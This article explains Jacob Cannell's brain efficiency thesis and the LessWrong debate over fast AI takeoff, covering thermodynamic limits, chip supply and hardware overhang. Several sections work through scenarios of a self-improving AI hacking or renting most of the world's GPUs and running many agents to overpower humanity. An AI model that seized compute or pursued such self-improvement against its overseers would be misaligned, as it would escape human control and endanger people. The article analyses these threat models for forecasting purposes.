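# Cannell's brain efficiency thesis and the debate over fast AI takeoff

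## What Cannell claims about the brain, and what counts as a fast takeoff

The brain efficiency thesis is the claim that the human brain is close to the best learning machine anyone could build by ordinary means with the same power, size and amount of experience. Jacob Cannell proposed it in 2022 as part of a debate over how quickly artificial intelligence will go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, which writers on AI risk call the takeoff speed. Some of them expect this to happen within days. Cannell thinks that unlikely, because if the brain is near the limits of ordinary hardware, the first human-level machine would have little room to improve.

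Cannell set out the thesis in *Brain Efficiency*, a long post published on the forum LessWrong in January 2022. In April 2023 he used it to argue against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who expects superintelligent AI to wipe out humanity, first in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* and a few days later in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*. Cannell lists his fields as neuroscience, deep learning (the training of large neural networks) and programming for GPUs, the graphics chips that run most AI. A former collaborator recalls that a research project they worked on together became vast.ai, a marketplace for renting GPUs.

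### Foom and slower takeoffs

The fastest case is usually called "foom", a word from the title of the book-length debate *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Cannell uses the word narrowly, to mean that an AI around human level becomes many orders of magnitude more intelligent within days or hours. (An order of magnitude, OOM for short, is a factor of ten, so six OOM is a factor of a million.) His example is a jump from the ability of one person to that of a civilization. The supposed cause is recursive self-improvement, in which the AI writes a better version of itself, which then writes a better one still. A jump that quick would give people one attempt at making the AI safe, with no chance to learn from a failure.

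Many outcomes lie between that and little change. One commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* expected a gain of about two orders of magnitude, give or take one, over six to twelve months, with people and AI systems building the first few generations together. Cannell agreed with much of a similar scenario from another commenter. In the comments on *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, an April 2023 rebuttal by the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil, he forecast decades of mostly smooth but still "crazy transformative" progress towards a singularity around 2048. So he argues against foom without claiming that AI is safe or will stay near human level.

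### The thesis and its qualifiers

Engineers call a design Pareto-optimal when they can't improve it in one respect without making it worse in another, and the set of all such designs is the Pareto frontier. A heavier car, for example, protects its passengers better but burns more fuel. Cannell claims that the brain lies near this frontier among machines under the same constraints, which he lists at the end of *Brain Efficiency*. Such a machine runs on 10 watts, has a radius of about 10 cm because a smaller one at that power would be too hard to cool, and learns from about 10 billion steps of experience, roughly what a person gets in 64 years at five glances or words a second.

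He also restricts the comparison to irreversible computing, meaning machines that erase information as they work and so have to give off heat. Brains and all commercial chips work this way. The claim does not cover reversible computers, which would save energy by avoiding erasure, or quantum computers. Cannell considers both too far from practical use to matter for near-term forecasts.

Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, and chips run a million times faster. Cannell argues that this doesn't make the brain inefficient, because power rises in proportion to the switching rate. A brain-like machine that uses 10 watts at a kilohertz would need about 10 kilowatts at a megahertz and 10 megawatts at a gigahertz. With 10 watts, a machine can have a huge, slow memory or a tiny, fast one, and he thinks the slow one is better for learning. His argument still allows for a much faster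 machine if enough power is available.

In a footnote to the 2022 post, Cannell sets aside the efficiency of learned mental software, such as the methods people use to discover theories of physics or invent new learning algorithms. He measures the brain on tasks that mattered in evolution, such as vision, and grants that it's bad at multiplying large numbers. Leaving out learned software is a large omission, because a reader could accept every figure in the post and still believe that a brain-sized machine might run much better software than ours. By 2023 Cannell was arguing that algorithms also had little room for improvement, but he called that argument "softer and less quantitative", and it doesn't follow from the energy figures.

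### Yudkowsky's figure and the Landauer bound

In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that the brain's computation is about "half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit". *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* quotes this passage and rounds the figure to six orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky's evidence was that to fire a spike, a neuron lets thousands of ions through each stretch of its membrane and then has to pump them back. He took this as a sign that large, recently evolved biological systems like brains aren't very efficient, and that a designer could do far better.

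This limit comes from Rolf Landauer at IBM. According to Physics World, he found in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature, that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, or 0.02 electronvolts (eV). Physicists first measured so little heat in 2012, when they tracked a tiny bead as it flipped between two wells in a laser trap (Johnston, *Wiping data will cost you energy*, 2012).

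Cannell estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second. A synaptic operation is whatever one connection between neurons does when a signal arrives. At ten watts, the brain uses about 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. Six OOM less would be 10⁻¹⁹ joules, or about 0.6 eV, which Cannell rounds to 1 eV. At Landauer's minimum energy per bit erasure, 0.6 eV would be enough for about thirty erasures, but at the energy Cannell considers realistic, it would not quite be enough for one.

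The two men are measuring against different limits, and Cannell's is higher partly because he requires bits to be reliable. He argues that the bare Landauer figure applies only if the erasure takes forever or fails about half the time. A bit with 0.02 eV behind it fails 49% of the time, and one with 0.1 eV fails about 1% of the time. A chip that switches billions of times a second needs roughly 1 eV per bit, and a conventional device turns all of that energy into heat at every step.

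Most of the gap comes from what he thinks a synapse does. He compares it to the step in an artificial neural network that multiplies an incoming signal by a stored weight. A synapse does this in analog form, with the number of ions representing the size of the answer, and that number is noisy. In his noise model, N ions or other carriers give a precision of about half of log₂ N bits, so each extra bit takes four times as many. On this account, the ions that Yudkowsky counted as waste are needed for precision. Eight bits takes 2¹⁶ ions, or about 65,000, which Cannell rounds up to 100,000. At 0.1 eV each, that's 10,000 eV per multiplication, so 10¹⁴ multiplications a second need at least 0.16 watts. His own range is 0.1 to 1 watt for the synapses, plus about the same for the wiring. That puts a 10-watt brain within "an OOM or so" (order of magnitude) of the limit for its size.

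Cannell allows that Yudkowsky may have had reversible computers in mind. If so, the two agree about the brain, and Yudkowsky loses an argument for quick hardware gains. But Cannell doubts this, because the energy spent pumping ions along an axon would be irrelevant in a comparison with a machine whose wires lose no energy.

### The dispute over the physics

DaemonicSigil disputed each step. The energy that keeps a bit stable needn't all turn into heat when the bit is erased, because a machine could in principle recover most of it. Physics also doesn't require multiplication to be analog. A digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers erases at most 16 bits, so the minimum energy it requires is under 0.32 eV. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

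| Operation | Joules | eV |
|---|---|---|
| One synaptic operation in the brain | 10⁻¹³ | 600,000 |
| Cannell's floor for an 8-bit analog multiplication | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 10,000 |
| One reliable bit operation in a conventional device | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 1 |
| Six OOM below the brain | 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.6 |
| DaemonicSigil's bound for an 8-bit digital multiplication | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.32 |
| Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit | 3 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.02 |

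According to DaemonicSigil, no law of physics rules out a machine that multiplies using a millionth of the brain's energy. This could be true even if Cannell is right that nobody knows how to build one.

Two days after the rebuttal, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel announced a contest in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023). He admired Cannell's analysis but felt unable to check it. He would reward entries that advanced the technical argument on either side, but excluded arguments about foom itself.

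DaemonicSigil answered with a simulation, in *Time and energy costs to erase a bit* (2023). An energy wall protects a bit while the computer needs it. A stray flip does no harm to a bit that is about to be erased, so the computer can lower the wall first. Erasing in that order used about 0.81 kT with an error rate of one in 10¹⁵, against roughly 20 kT for the standard method, though it took several times longer than erasing a bit that had no wall. Cannell objected that the 0.81 kT was an average over many erasures and that moving the wall must also use up energy. DaemonicSigil replied that only the energy figure was an average, and that a wall which moves the same way every time creates no new information to erase. Mike Frank, a reversible-computing researcher whom both had cited, commented that his own higher figure was for conventional designs that discard the signal energy. Erasing a bit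 with less energy is possible in theory, but it generally takes more time, and most analyses ignore the energy that the control machinery needs. So Cannell's 1 eV is a fair description of the chips people make, but it isn't a universal minimum.

The argument over wires was similar. Cannell modelled a wire as a chain of tiles, each about a nanometre long, that copies the bit to the next tile and loses one bit's worth of energy. The model predicts about 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules) per bit per millimetre at 1 volt, or 10 femtojoules at 0.1 volts with elaborate error correction. Real chip wires use about that much, which he took as strong support for the model.

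Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training, rejected this picture in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023). When the voltage on a short wire changes, it changes along the whole length at once, so no tile copies anything from its neighbour. Byrnes attributes the losses to designers using the same voltage for wires as for transistors. Ordinary transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but the wires need only 0.7 millivolts. Since the loss grows with the square of the voltage, the wires lose about half a million times more energy than necessary, which happens to match Yudkowsky's number. Byrnes's formula also gives figures close to those for real chips, so the match that impressed Cannell doesn't favour either model. But Byrnes doesn't expect anyone to achieve those energy savings soon, because they would require new kinds of switch or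 billions of tiny voltage converters, and the best of these so far are laboratory demonstrations.

Another entrant, spxtr, gave a counterexample using 100 metres of commercial coaxial cable. It loses about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, about 200 times less than the lower of Cannell's two figures. Coaxial cable is far too thick for a chip, and Cannell used this point in his defence. He regretted calling the bound fundamental and recast it as a tradeoff between energy and size in dense wiring.

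Gietelink Oldenziel, the organiser, announced the result in July 2023 in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*. Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Ege Erdil, who had first suggested the cable test, got $150 each, with Cannell contributing some of the money. Gietelink Oldenziel, who calls his assessment a layman's, had been sympathetic enough to Cannell's ideas to give a talk on them, but became "much more skeptical". He now thinks the tile model is probably invalid, but still finds many of Cannell's points about design tradeoffs sensible.

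It's still unsettled how much work a synapse does, and I expect that to matter more than the wires. Each signal across a synapse involves around 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules, and one commenter in the *$250 prize* thread couldn't see how a process with so many irreversible steps could be anywhere near a thermodynamic limit. Cannell replied that deep learning networks seem to need about 8 bits per weight to learn. Another commenter accepted that a precise analog multiplication takes a lot of energy but doubted that thinking requires one at every synapse. Modeling a synapse may take much more computation than the synapse contributes to thought. If so, Cannell has shown at most that nobody can simulate a brain synapse by synapse on much less than 10 watts, and it could still be possible to get the same abilities with less power in another way.

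The cooling condition is weaker still. Cannell calculated how hot the brain would get if it gave off 10 watts and lost heat only by radiation. He used a surface area of 0.01 square metres, which is that of a 10 cm square, but a sphere with a 10 cm radius has over twelve times as much. Critics in the thread made the more important point that brains and chips both lose heat by contact with something cooler, such as blood or a metal heat sink, and that an engineer can choose a much colder coolant than blood. Cannell answered that radiation was only his starting point and that the link between size and temperature wasn't a core claim.

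Cannell also conceded a point about wording. Under DaemonicSigil's post, a commenter complained that he used "near thermodynamic efficiency limits" as shorthand for the far less striking claim of being near the limit unless someone makes progress on reversible computing. Cannell called this fair and said he should at least write "limits for conventional computation". But he rejected the commenter's further claim that his case against Yudkowsky needed the stronger version. He compared himself to a physicist checking whether one particular bomb test would ignite the atmosphere, who doesn't have to prove that no future technology could. The scenario he was checking starts with an AI slightly smarter than people that runs on ordinary GPUs and rewrites its own code.

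## From an efficient brain to a takeoff limited by chips

An AI that rewrites its own code can become much more intelligent through better software, better chips or more chips. Cannell argues that none of these can deliver many orders of magnitude of improvement within days. The brain efficiency thesis mostly concerns better chips, and the rest of his case depends on how much computing power exists and how fast people can build more.

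### The argument in steps

*Brain Efficiency* links takeoff speed to how much chips can still improve at brain parity, the point where an AI system matches the general abilities of one human brain. The argument goes like this:

1. AI will reach brain parity on conventional, irreversible chips.
2. If the brain were about six OOM short of the practical limits on energy efficiency, chips could improve by about six more OOM after parity.
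3. At ordinary rates this would take perhaps two decades, but AI systems could compress it into a much shorter time. That would be a hard takeoff.
4. The brain is in fact close to those limits, so chips good enough for parity will already have used up most of their room to improve.
5. Little hardware progress is then left for AI to speed up, so the takeoff is slower.

Cannell's figure of two decades for six OOM looks too short. Six OOM is about twenty doublings, so his figure implies one a year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, reports in *What you need to know about AI chips* that performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s. At that rate, six OOM takes fifty years. Cannell himself later compared a gain of six OOM in energy efficiency to the gap between Intel's 286 processor and a 2022 graphics card, which took forty years. The longer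 figures strengthen his argument, because an AI would have to fit more work into a few days.

Step 4 is harder to accept, even for someone who grants all the physics. An AI in a data center can match a brain while using far more power. Cannell estimates that the first brain-like agents would need up to a kilowatt each, and that later hardware and software would bring this down to about 10 watts. On his figures, efficiency could still improve up to a hundredfold after AI matches the brain, which is much less than a millionfold but still a lot. He expects these gains to require neuromorphic chips, which store data and compute in the same place, as synapses do.

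### Intelligence and training compute

In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell measures an agent's intelligence by how strongly its possible actions are tied to what later happens in the world. (Formally, this is the mutual information between the agent's current actions and future observable states.) To have that kind of influence, the agent has to predict what its actions will lead to, and learning to predict takes a lot of computing. He counts computing in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. Intelligence can't exceed the smaller of these two products:

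- intelligence per FLOP × FLOP per joule × joules
- intelligence per FLOP × FLOP per dollar × dollars

The top line gives the most intelligence that an energy supply allows, and the bottom line gives the most that a budget allows. Better software raises intelligence per FLOP, and better chips raise FLOP per joule or per dollar. Adding chips takes more energy and money.

Software appears in both lines of the formula, so a tenfold gain there raises the ceiling tenfold whether energy or money is the tighter limit. A gain in FLOP per joule helps only if energy is the tighter limit, and FLOP per joule is the only part of the formula that the physics behind the thesis concerns. Cannell accepts that most of the uncertainty about a sudden jump lies in software.

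Unless software improves sharply, Cannell expects capability to follow the total computation used in training. In 2022 he called this cumulative optimization power and wrote it as P = C × T, where C is the number of operations per cycle and T is the number of training cycles. An animal's training is its life up to maturity. He estimated P for various brains and neural networks and found that ranking them by P roughly matched how most people would rank their intelligence.

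| System | Operations in training |
|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10¹¹ |
| Honey bee | 10¹⁷ |
| AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Cat | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Raven | 2 × 10²² |
| VPT, which plays Minecraft | 5 × 10²² |
| GPT-3, a 2020 language model | 3 × 10²³ |
| Human, to about age 30 | 10²⁵ |
| Ethereum mining, 2018–2022 | 5 × 10²⁸ |

The human figure starts from 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second over 10⁹ seconds, or 10²³ in all. Cannell multiplies this by about a hundred because the brain's activity is sparse, and he thinks a conventional network needs roughly a hundred times as many operations to do the same work. For training on GPUs, he gives a range of 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP.

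The last row shows that computing alone isn't enough. Miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum used thousands of times more computing than a human brain does in a lifetime, and produced no intelligence. So P limits what a system can do but doesn't guarantee that it can do anything, and the pattern holds only among systems that already learn well. The ranking is also partly subjective, since there is no agreed scale for comparing a raven with a program that plays Minecraft. Cannell concedes that human-level AI may need new algorithms, but he thinks ideas are easy to come up with and testing them takes a lot of computing. From this model he put the chance of human-level AI by 2032 at 75%, so the slow takeoff he expects could still start soon.

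One commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* objected that the same reasoning would apply to animal brains, which are presumably efficient too, yet humans still left other animals far behind. Cannell estimates in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* that the human brain gets only about ten times the training compute of other primate brains, roughly threefold from its size and threefold from a longer childhood. He argues that this was enough for language, which let each person learn from earlier generations, and he calls this a one-time transition that AI can't repeat. That may be right, but it's a claim about culture and history, and the efficiency of synapses isn't evidence for or against it.

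### Nanotechnology and new factories

Yudkowsky has suggested that an AI could get better hardware through nanotechnology. In his example, it persuades somebody to mix proteins in a beaker, the proteins form a tiny factory, and the factory builds more advanced machines. Cannell thinks this is "probably mostly a pipe dream". He argues that living cells are already nanomachines that copy DNA and rearrange matter using close to the minimum energy. The kinds of nanotechnology most likely to work would resemble biology, so an AI that used them to build computers would end up with something like a million brains in vats. These would run slowly to save energy and take years or decades to train.

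This shows less than Cannell wants, because a machine that wastes energy can still be fast. A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* pointed out that efficiency has many measures, such as physical tasks per second, and that human brains and bodies are far from the limit on many of them. But the foom scenario needs nanotechnology to deliver vastly more computing within days. Cannell complains that Yudkowsky has never offered a technical plan that anyone could check, though he grants that publishing one might be dangerous.

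A new GPU takes months or years to bring to market, and expanding chip production takes far longer than a few weeks, so an AI taking off within weeks would have to use chips that already exist. It also can't count on finding a much bigger computer than the one it trained on. In 2023 the largest supercomputers were less than four orders of magnitude ahead of the GPUs in Cannell's home, and the first human-level AI would probably come from a machine near the top of that range.

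### The bound from existing GPUs

If the AI got hold of every high-end GPU in the world, it would have fewer than a million, by Cannell's estimate. He based this on Nvidia's annual revenue of $27 billion and a price of about $27,000 per flagship GPU, which implies a few hundred thousand new ones a year after allowing for Nvidia's other products. Each performs about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), so a million of them would deliver about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP a day and 6 × 10²⁶ a week.

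Cannell assumes that an AI improves itself by designing a better network or learning algorithm and then training it from scratch, and that each new level of capability takes ten times as much training compute as the last. If human level requires 10²⁶ FLOP, the next level requires 10²⁷, which takes all the world's GPUs about 12 days. If human level requires only 10²⁴, the first level above it takes about three hours and the second a little over a day, but the third isn't finished until day 13. Cannell's estimate that "perhaps 3 levels" would fit into a week is therefore slightly generous. He also notes that successive GPT models seem to be a hundredfold apart in training compute. If human level requires 10²⁶ FLOP, the first step of that size would take almost four months.

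A commenter doubted that the AI would need to retrain each time. The commenter imagined AI researchers mostly fine-tuning existing models and combining them, with only occasional large training runs, so each round of improvement would be quick. Cannell replied that large runs are how these models acquire lasting knowledge. If he's wrong, the bound limits cycle time much less.

He gives a low probability to a foom on existing chips because it would need all of the following:

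- The AI has the money or the hacking skill to take over a very large share of the world's GPUs for at least a day. Cannell guessed that about 10% were available to rent, and that renting every flagship GPU would cost over $20 million a day.
- Its design is far better than what other teams are already using.
- Training across data centers all over the world works about as well as training in one place. Otherwise the usable computing falls by a factor of 10 to 100, and each cycle takes that much longer.
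- Human-level AI costs 10²⁴ FLOP or less to train.

Cannell adds that a foom would be more likely if matching the brain took only the low end of his compute range, if there were a breakthrough in decentralized training, if many more GPUs became available to rent, or if Moore's Law sped up.

### The bound with 2026 hardware

The stock of chips is far larger than when Cannell did this calculation. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, companies had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100 GPUs, of which about 16 million were running. An H100 does roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, which is Cannell's figure for a high-end GPU. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts other chips to H100s by comparing their peak speeds at 8-bit precision.

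The largest single data center now has more computing capacity than Cannell estimated for the whole world. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Training runs have grown too, and the largest that Epoch AI lists, Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, five times the top of Cannell's range for human level. The table gives the total time to reach a level above human for three possible amounts of compute for human-level AI, again assuming that each level takes ten times more compute than the last.

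| Chips in use | Three levels up, from 10²⁴ FLOP | One level up, from 10²⁶ FLOP | One level up, from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million (Cannell's 2023 world total) | 13 days | 12 days | 58 days |
| 1.5 million (Colossus 2) | 9 days | 8 days | 39 days |
| 16 million (world, end of 2025) | 19 hours | 17 hours | 4 days |

All these times are too short, because real training runs don't reach a chip's peak speed. But the world's stock of chips has kept growing. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, which would mean about 40 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2026.

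Cannell's argument from scarcity is much weaker now. He assumed that an AI would need to seize GPUs all over the world and make them train together. An AI at a leading company could now get the same computing power from one site, possibly with permission. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, but even a quarter of that would match Cannell's figure for the whole world.

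The argument that each level needs ten times as much compute as the last has held up much better. Sixteen times as many chips would allow only a little more than one extra level in the same time. If human level takes 10²⁶ FLOP, the 16 million chips would finish a second level after about eight days and a third after eighty. Six levels would take them about 220 years. If human level takes 10²⁴ FLOP, six levels would still take more than two years. With 2026 hardware, an AI with sole use of every chip in the world might gain one or two OOM in about a week, or nearly four in the 10²⁴ case. Gaining more than that within days would require better software, which this calculation leaves out.

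The record since 2023 offers some support for Cannell. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If his range is right, companies have had enough computing power for human-level AI since then, and nothing like a foom has followed. Cannell treats each year that passes this way as evidence against a sudden jump. This evidence is weaker if those models still couldn't do AI research by themselves, since nobody expects a foom before models can.

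### Moore's Law and the bet that nobody made

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Cannell expected it to end soon and used this as evidence for the brain efficiency thesis. If brains were six orders of magnitude short of the limits, he argued, chips should overtake them in energy efficiency long before transistors stop shrinking. Instead, transistors were nearing their smallest practical size while brains were still ahead. This is a reasonable point about silicon transistors, but it doesn't show that every other kind of switch would hit the same limit.

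In 2022 Cannell estimated that chips could eventually hold a hundred times as many transistors as those of 2021, but with only about three times the energy efficiency. A GPU at that limit would have 3 trillion transistors and need an unrealistic 10 kilowatts to run them all at full speed. Yet Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, already does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 from 2020, according to Epoch AI. The comparison isn't exact, because Cannell was estimating the energy that transistors need, and chips also improve through better design. Computation per watt can therefore keep rising after transistors have nearly stopped improving.

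A LessWrong commenter, habryka, offered Cannell a $1,000 bet at even odds that FLOP per dollar would double at least every three years for the next six years. Cannell said he might accept once they agreed on how to measure chips and prices, but they never made the bet. He explained that his claim was about transistor density and that he expected some further progress in FLOP per dollar. Later he noted that Nvidia had raised the H100's price about as much as its performance, and said he probably should have taken a bet restricted to flagship GPUs.

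Cannell would so far be losing either version of the bet. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar across all AI chips sold has risen by about 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. Even the slow end of the 90% confidence interval, 2.3 years, is shorter than the three years in the bet. Cannell was partly right about the H100, which gave buyers only about a quarter more performance per dollar than the A100 in early 2023, and the market average barely moved until the middle of 2024. Nvidia's Blackwell chips then arrived, and by late 2025 the GB300 offered nearly four times the A100's early-2023 performance per dollar. The six years aren't over, and a referee might get somewhat different numbers because Epoch AI uses purchase prices and Cannell preferred rental prices.

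Losing the bet wouldn't weaken Cannell's case about takeoff much, because improving by six orders of magnitude at 49% a year would still take about 35 years. One source of past gains is also nearly exhausted, since chips have gone from 32-bit numbers to 8 or even 4 bits, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower. For better chips to cause a foom, AI would have to speed up hardware progress thousands of times, including the parts that happen in factories.

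### What limits the supply of chips

Those factories depend on a handful of companies. TSMC, mostly in Taiwan, makes nearly all the leading AI chips. Its most advanced production lines need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identified this memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins it to the processor, as the bottlenecks in 2025, rather than the processors themselves. An AI that designed a much better processor would still have to wait for memory and packaging.

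Supply is still growing quickly. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, twice what Cannell had counted for the whole world three years earlier.

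Buildings and electricity take longer. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data center takes about two years to build, and that Meta's Hyperion should have more than twice the capacity of Colossus 2 by January 2028. Existing chips are already in use. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that language models read and write, seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. An AI that wanted to rent a large share of the world's chips would have to outbid the companies using them, and one that took them without paying would interrupt services, which customers would quickly notice.

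## Hardware overhang and the objection from scale

If the world's existing chips could run millions of human-level agents, AI could become far more powerful than any person without better chips. Writers on AI call this a hardware overhang, meaning that far more computing power exists than the first human-level AI needs. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon described it in 2012 as a "computing overhang", and Nick Bostrom used the present name in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. People arguing about Cannell's thesis often run together three separate claims:

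- Physics leaves room for chips much better than today's.
- The world already has many more chips than one human-level AI needs (a stock overhang).
- The computers that trained the AI can run many copies of it once training ends (a training overhang).

The brain efficiency thesis directly concerns only how much better chips could get. As Byrnes pointed out under *Brain Efficiency*, making better chips takes too long to matter in a takeoff of days, weeks or months. Cannell later told habryka that the thermodynamic argument was mostly relevant to nanotechnology.

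The thesis indirectly makes a stock overhang more likely. If a 10-watt brain is close to the physical limits, it can't be doing much more computation than a GPU, so a human-level AI shouldn't need a huge number of GPUs. Cannell drew this conclusion and counted it as a reason to expect human-level AI soon.

### How many agents the chips could run

Cannell estimated in 2022 that a single GPU was fast enough to run a brain-sized network at the speed of a brain, but had less than a thousandth of the memory it needed. Holding one network would therefore take about 1,000 GPUs, which could then run about 1,000 copies of it in parallel. He thought that once researchers worked out what was still unknown about the brain, this cluster could also train the network in a month or less, for about $1 million. In a month, 1,000 copies would collect a total of 83 years of experience, about a human lifetime.

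This amounts to saying that a stock overhang already existed and that only missing knowledge kept it from being used. Cannell estimated that the chips Nvidia produced in 2021 alone had the computing power of about 5 million brains, although about half of Nvidia's revenue came from consumer cards, which have little memory for this kind of work.

The $1 million figure depends on a low training requirement. Even at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, 1,000 GPUs perform only about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, which is near the bottom of Cannell's range of 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP for training human-level AI. At the top of the range, the same cluster would need more than three years.

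By 2023 Cannell was using a more demanding example, in which each human equivalent needed ten GPUs and 10 kilowatts. The table applies both figures to his estimate of the number of high-end GPUs in the world in 2023 and to Epoch AI's more recent estimates, which are in H100 equivalents. It uses Cannell's figure of one kilowatt per GPU.

| GPUs | Agents at one GPU each | Agents at ten GPUs each | Power |
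|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million (world, 2023) | 1 million | 100,000 | 1 GW |
| 1.5 million (Colossus 2) | 1.5 million | 150,000 | 1.5 GW |
| 16 million (world, end of 2025) | 16 million | 1.6 million | 16 GW |
| 40 million (world, end of 2026, if growth held) | 40 million | 4 million | 40 GW |

On either figure, a stock overhang would exist as soon as somebody had the right software. But these agents would think at about human speed. Cannell stressed that a million GPUs can run more copies of a brain-sized network but can't run one copy a thousand times faster, because moving its weights in and out of memory takes too long.

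The size of a training overhang depends on how much computing the training took. Suppose human-level AI takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train and a company spreads the work over three months. It needs about 13,000 GPUs running at full speed, which could afterwards run between 1,300 and 13,000 agents. If training takes only 10²⁵ FLOP, the numbers of GPUs and agents both fall by a factor of ten. So a high training requirement slows each round of retraining, but it also lets the company run more agents after the first training run.

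Cannell thinks the workforce would be smaller than the training speed suggests. During training, a GPU can process all the words of a text at once, but a finished language model has to write its answer one word at a time, which uses the chip much less efficiently. He estimated that GPT-4 took in over a hundred human lifetimes of text in about three months, roughly 10,000 times faster than a person could, and noted that it had this advantage only while training. He also expects human-level agents to keep learning as they work, which would leave less computing power for running copies.

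### Birds, planes and the electricity bill

The commenter Vaniver objected to *Brain Efficiency* on the grounds that something can be efficient by one measure and hopeless by another. Birds fly farther on each calorie, but planes get from New York to London much faster, and fuel is cheap enough that the waste is acceptable. Anyone who expected aircraft to improve slowly until they matched the efficiency of birds would have been badly wrong. Brains evolved when calories were scarce and cooling was difficult, and a body can't add a second one. Vaniver could run a 200-watt GPU at home for almost nothing and add another with only mild hassle.

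Cannell answered that electricity, though cheap, would still bring the cost of power and cooling to about $2,000 a year for an agent using one kilowatt. Renting the hardware as well would raise the total to about $5,000 a year on the cheapest market, or $20,000 with the GPUs that companies use. He concluded that AI would have little or no cost advantage over people in low-paid robotic work and perhaps a tenfold advantage in programming or research. If human-level software appeared suddenly, buyers would also bid up GPU prices, erasing most of that advantage at least until factories could make more.

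Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied that $2,000 a year "is nothing" for an agent that can do a person's job. He therefore considered energy as irrelevant to forecasting AI as cheese. A design that consumed a billion kilograms of cheese a second would be impossible to run, but no real design comes near that limit. Cannell agreed that AI could use a hundred or a thousand times more energy than the brain and still be worth running, but not a billion times more. He also accepted that energy was probably not a tight constraint on early human-level AI.

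The objection still fails with the 2023 figure of 10 kilowatts. Power and cooling would then cost about $20,000 a year, which is still well below a researcher's salary, and the agent can work day and night. Byrnes made the same point in the thread for the $250 prize. He said that even an AI using a thousand times as much power as a brain would have electricity costs below his local minimum wage, and that the world would run out of GPUs long before it ran out of electricity for them. Cannell largely agreed and called GPU production "by far the current bottleneck".

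The 16 million H100 equivalents running at the end of 2025 would need about 16 gigawatts, or 0.3% of the 5 terawatts that Cannell takes as an upper limit on the world's current power production. Connecting a large data center to the grid can take years, but that delay is a construction problem and doesn't depend on how close brains are to a thermodynamic limit.

### A brain the size of a factory

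In a comment on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, habryka argued that even if Cannell were right about the brain, a superintelligence could "just make a brain the size of a factory" and easily defeat humanity. Humans use most of their energy for things other than thinking, so he thought there was room to grow by 10 to 30 orders of magnitude without making chips any denser. He thought the energy from a single power plant would probably be enough for a superintelligence to overpower humanity.

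Cannell called this "wildly ridiculous" and asked for calculations. A gigawatt plant could power about a million GPUs, 50 to 100 times the size of the cluster he thought had trained GPT-4. In 2023, a cluster that large would have cost over $100 billion, and Nvidia would have had to grow about tenfold to supply the chips. He doubted that even 100,000 copies of the model trained on it could easily disempower humanity. Colossus 2 is already bigger than this hypothetical data center, so the difficulty of building one is no longer much of an objection, but that doesn't resolve his doubt about what the model could do.

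The range of 10 to 30 OOM is too generous for anything that could happen soon. At the brain's 10 watts each, a gigawatt would run 100 million brains, or eight OOM more than one. All 5 terawatts would give between 11 and 12 OOM, and 30 OOM would take more power than the Sun gives off. On the GPUs of Cannell's 2023 example, a gigawatt gives five OOM. But habryka's argument doesn't depend on the larger numbers if 100,000 capable agents under one controller are enough.

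Matthew Barnett, another commenter, raised a better objection to a single giant brain, that training it would take too long. He assumed that human-level AI takes 10²⁸ FLOP to train and used the Chinchilla scaling laws, under which a network's training data should grow in proportion to its size. A network 10,000 times larger would need 10,000 times more data, so the total computation would rise by a factor of 100 million, to 10³⁶ FLOP. The 16 million chips would take about two million years to do this. Barnett expected earlier AI systems, somewhat smarter than people, to make human labor obsolete long before anyone trained one that large.

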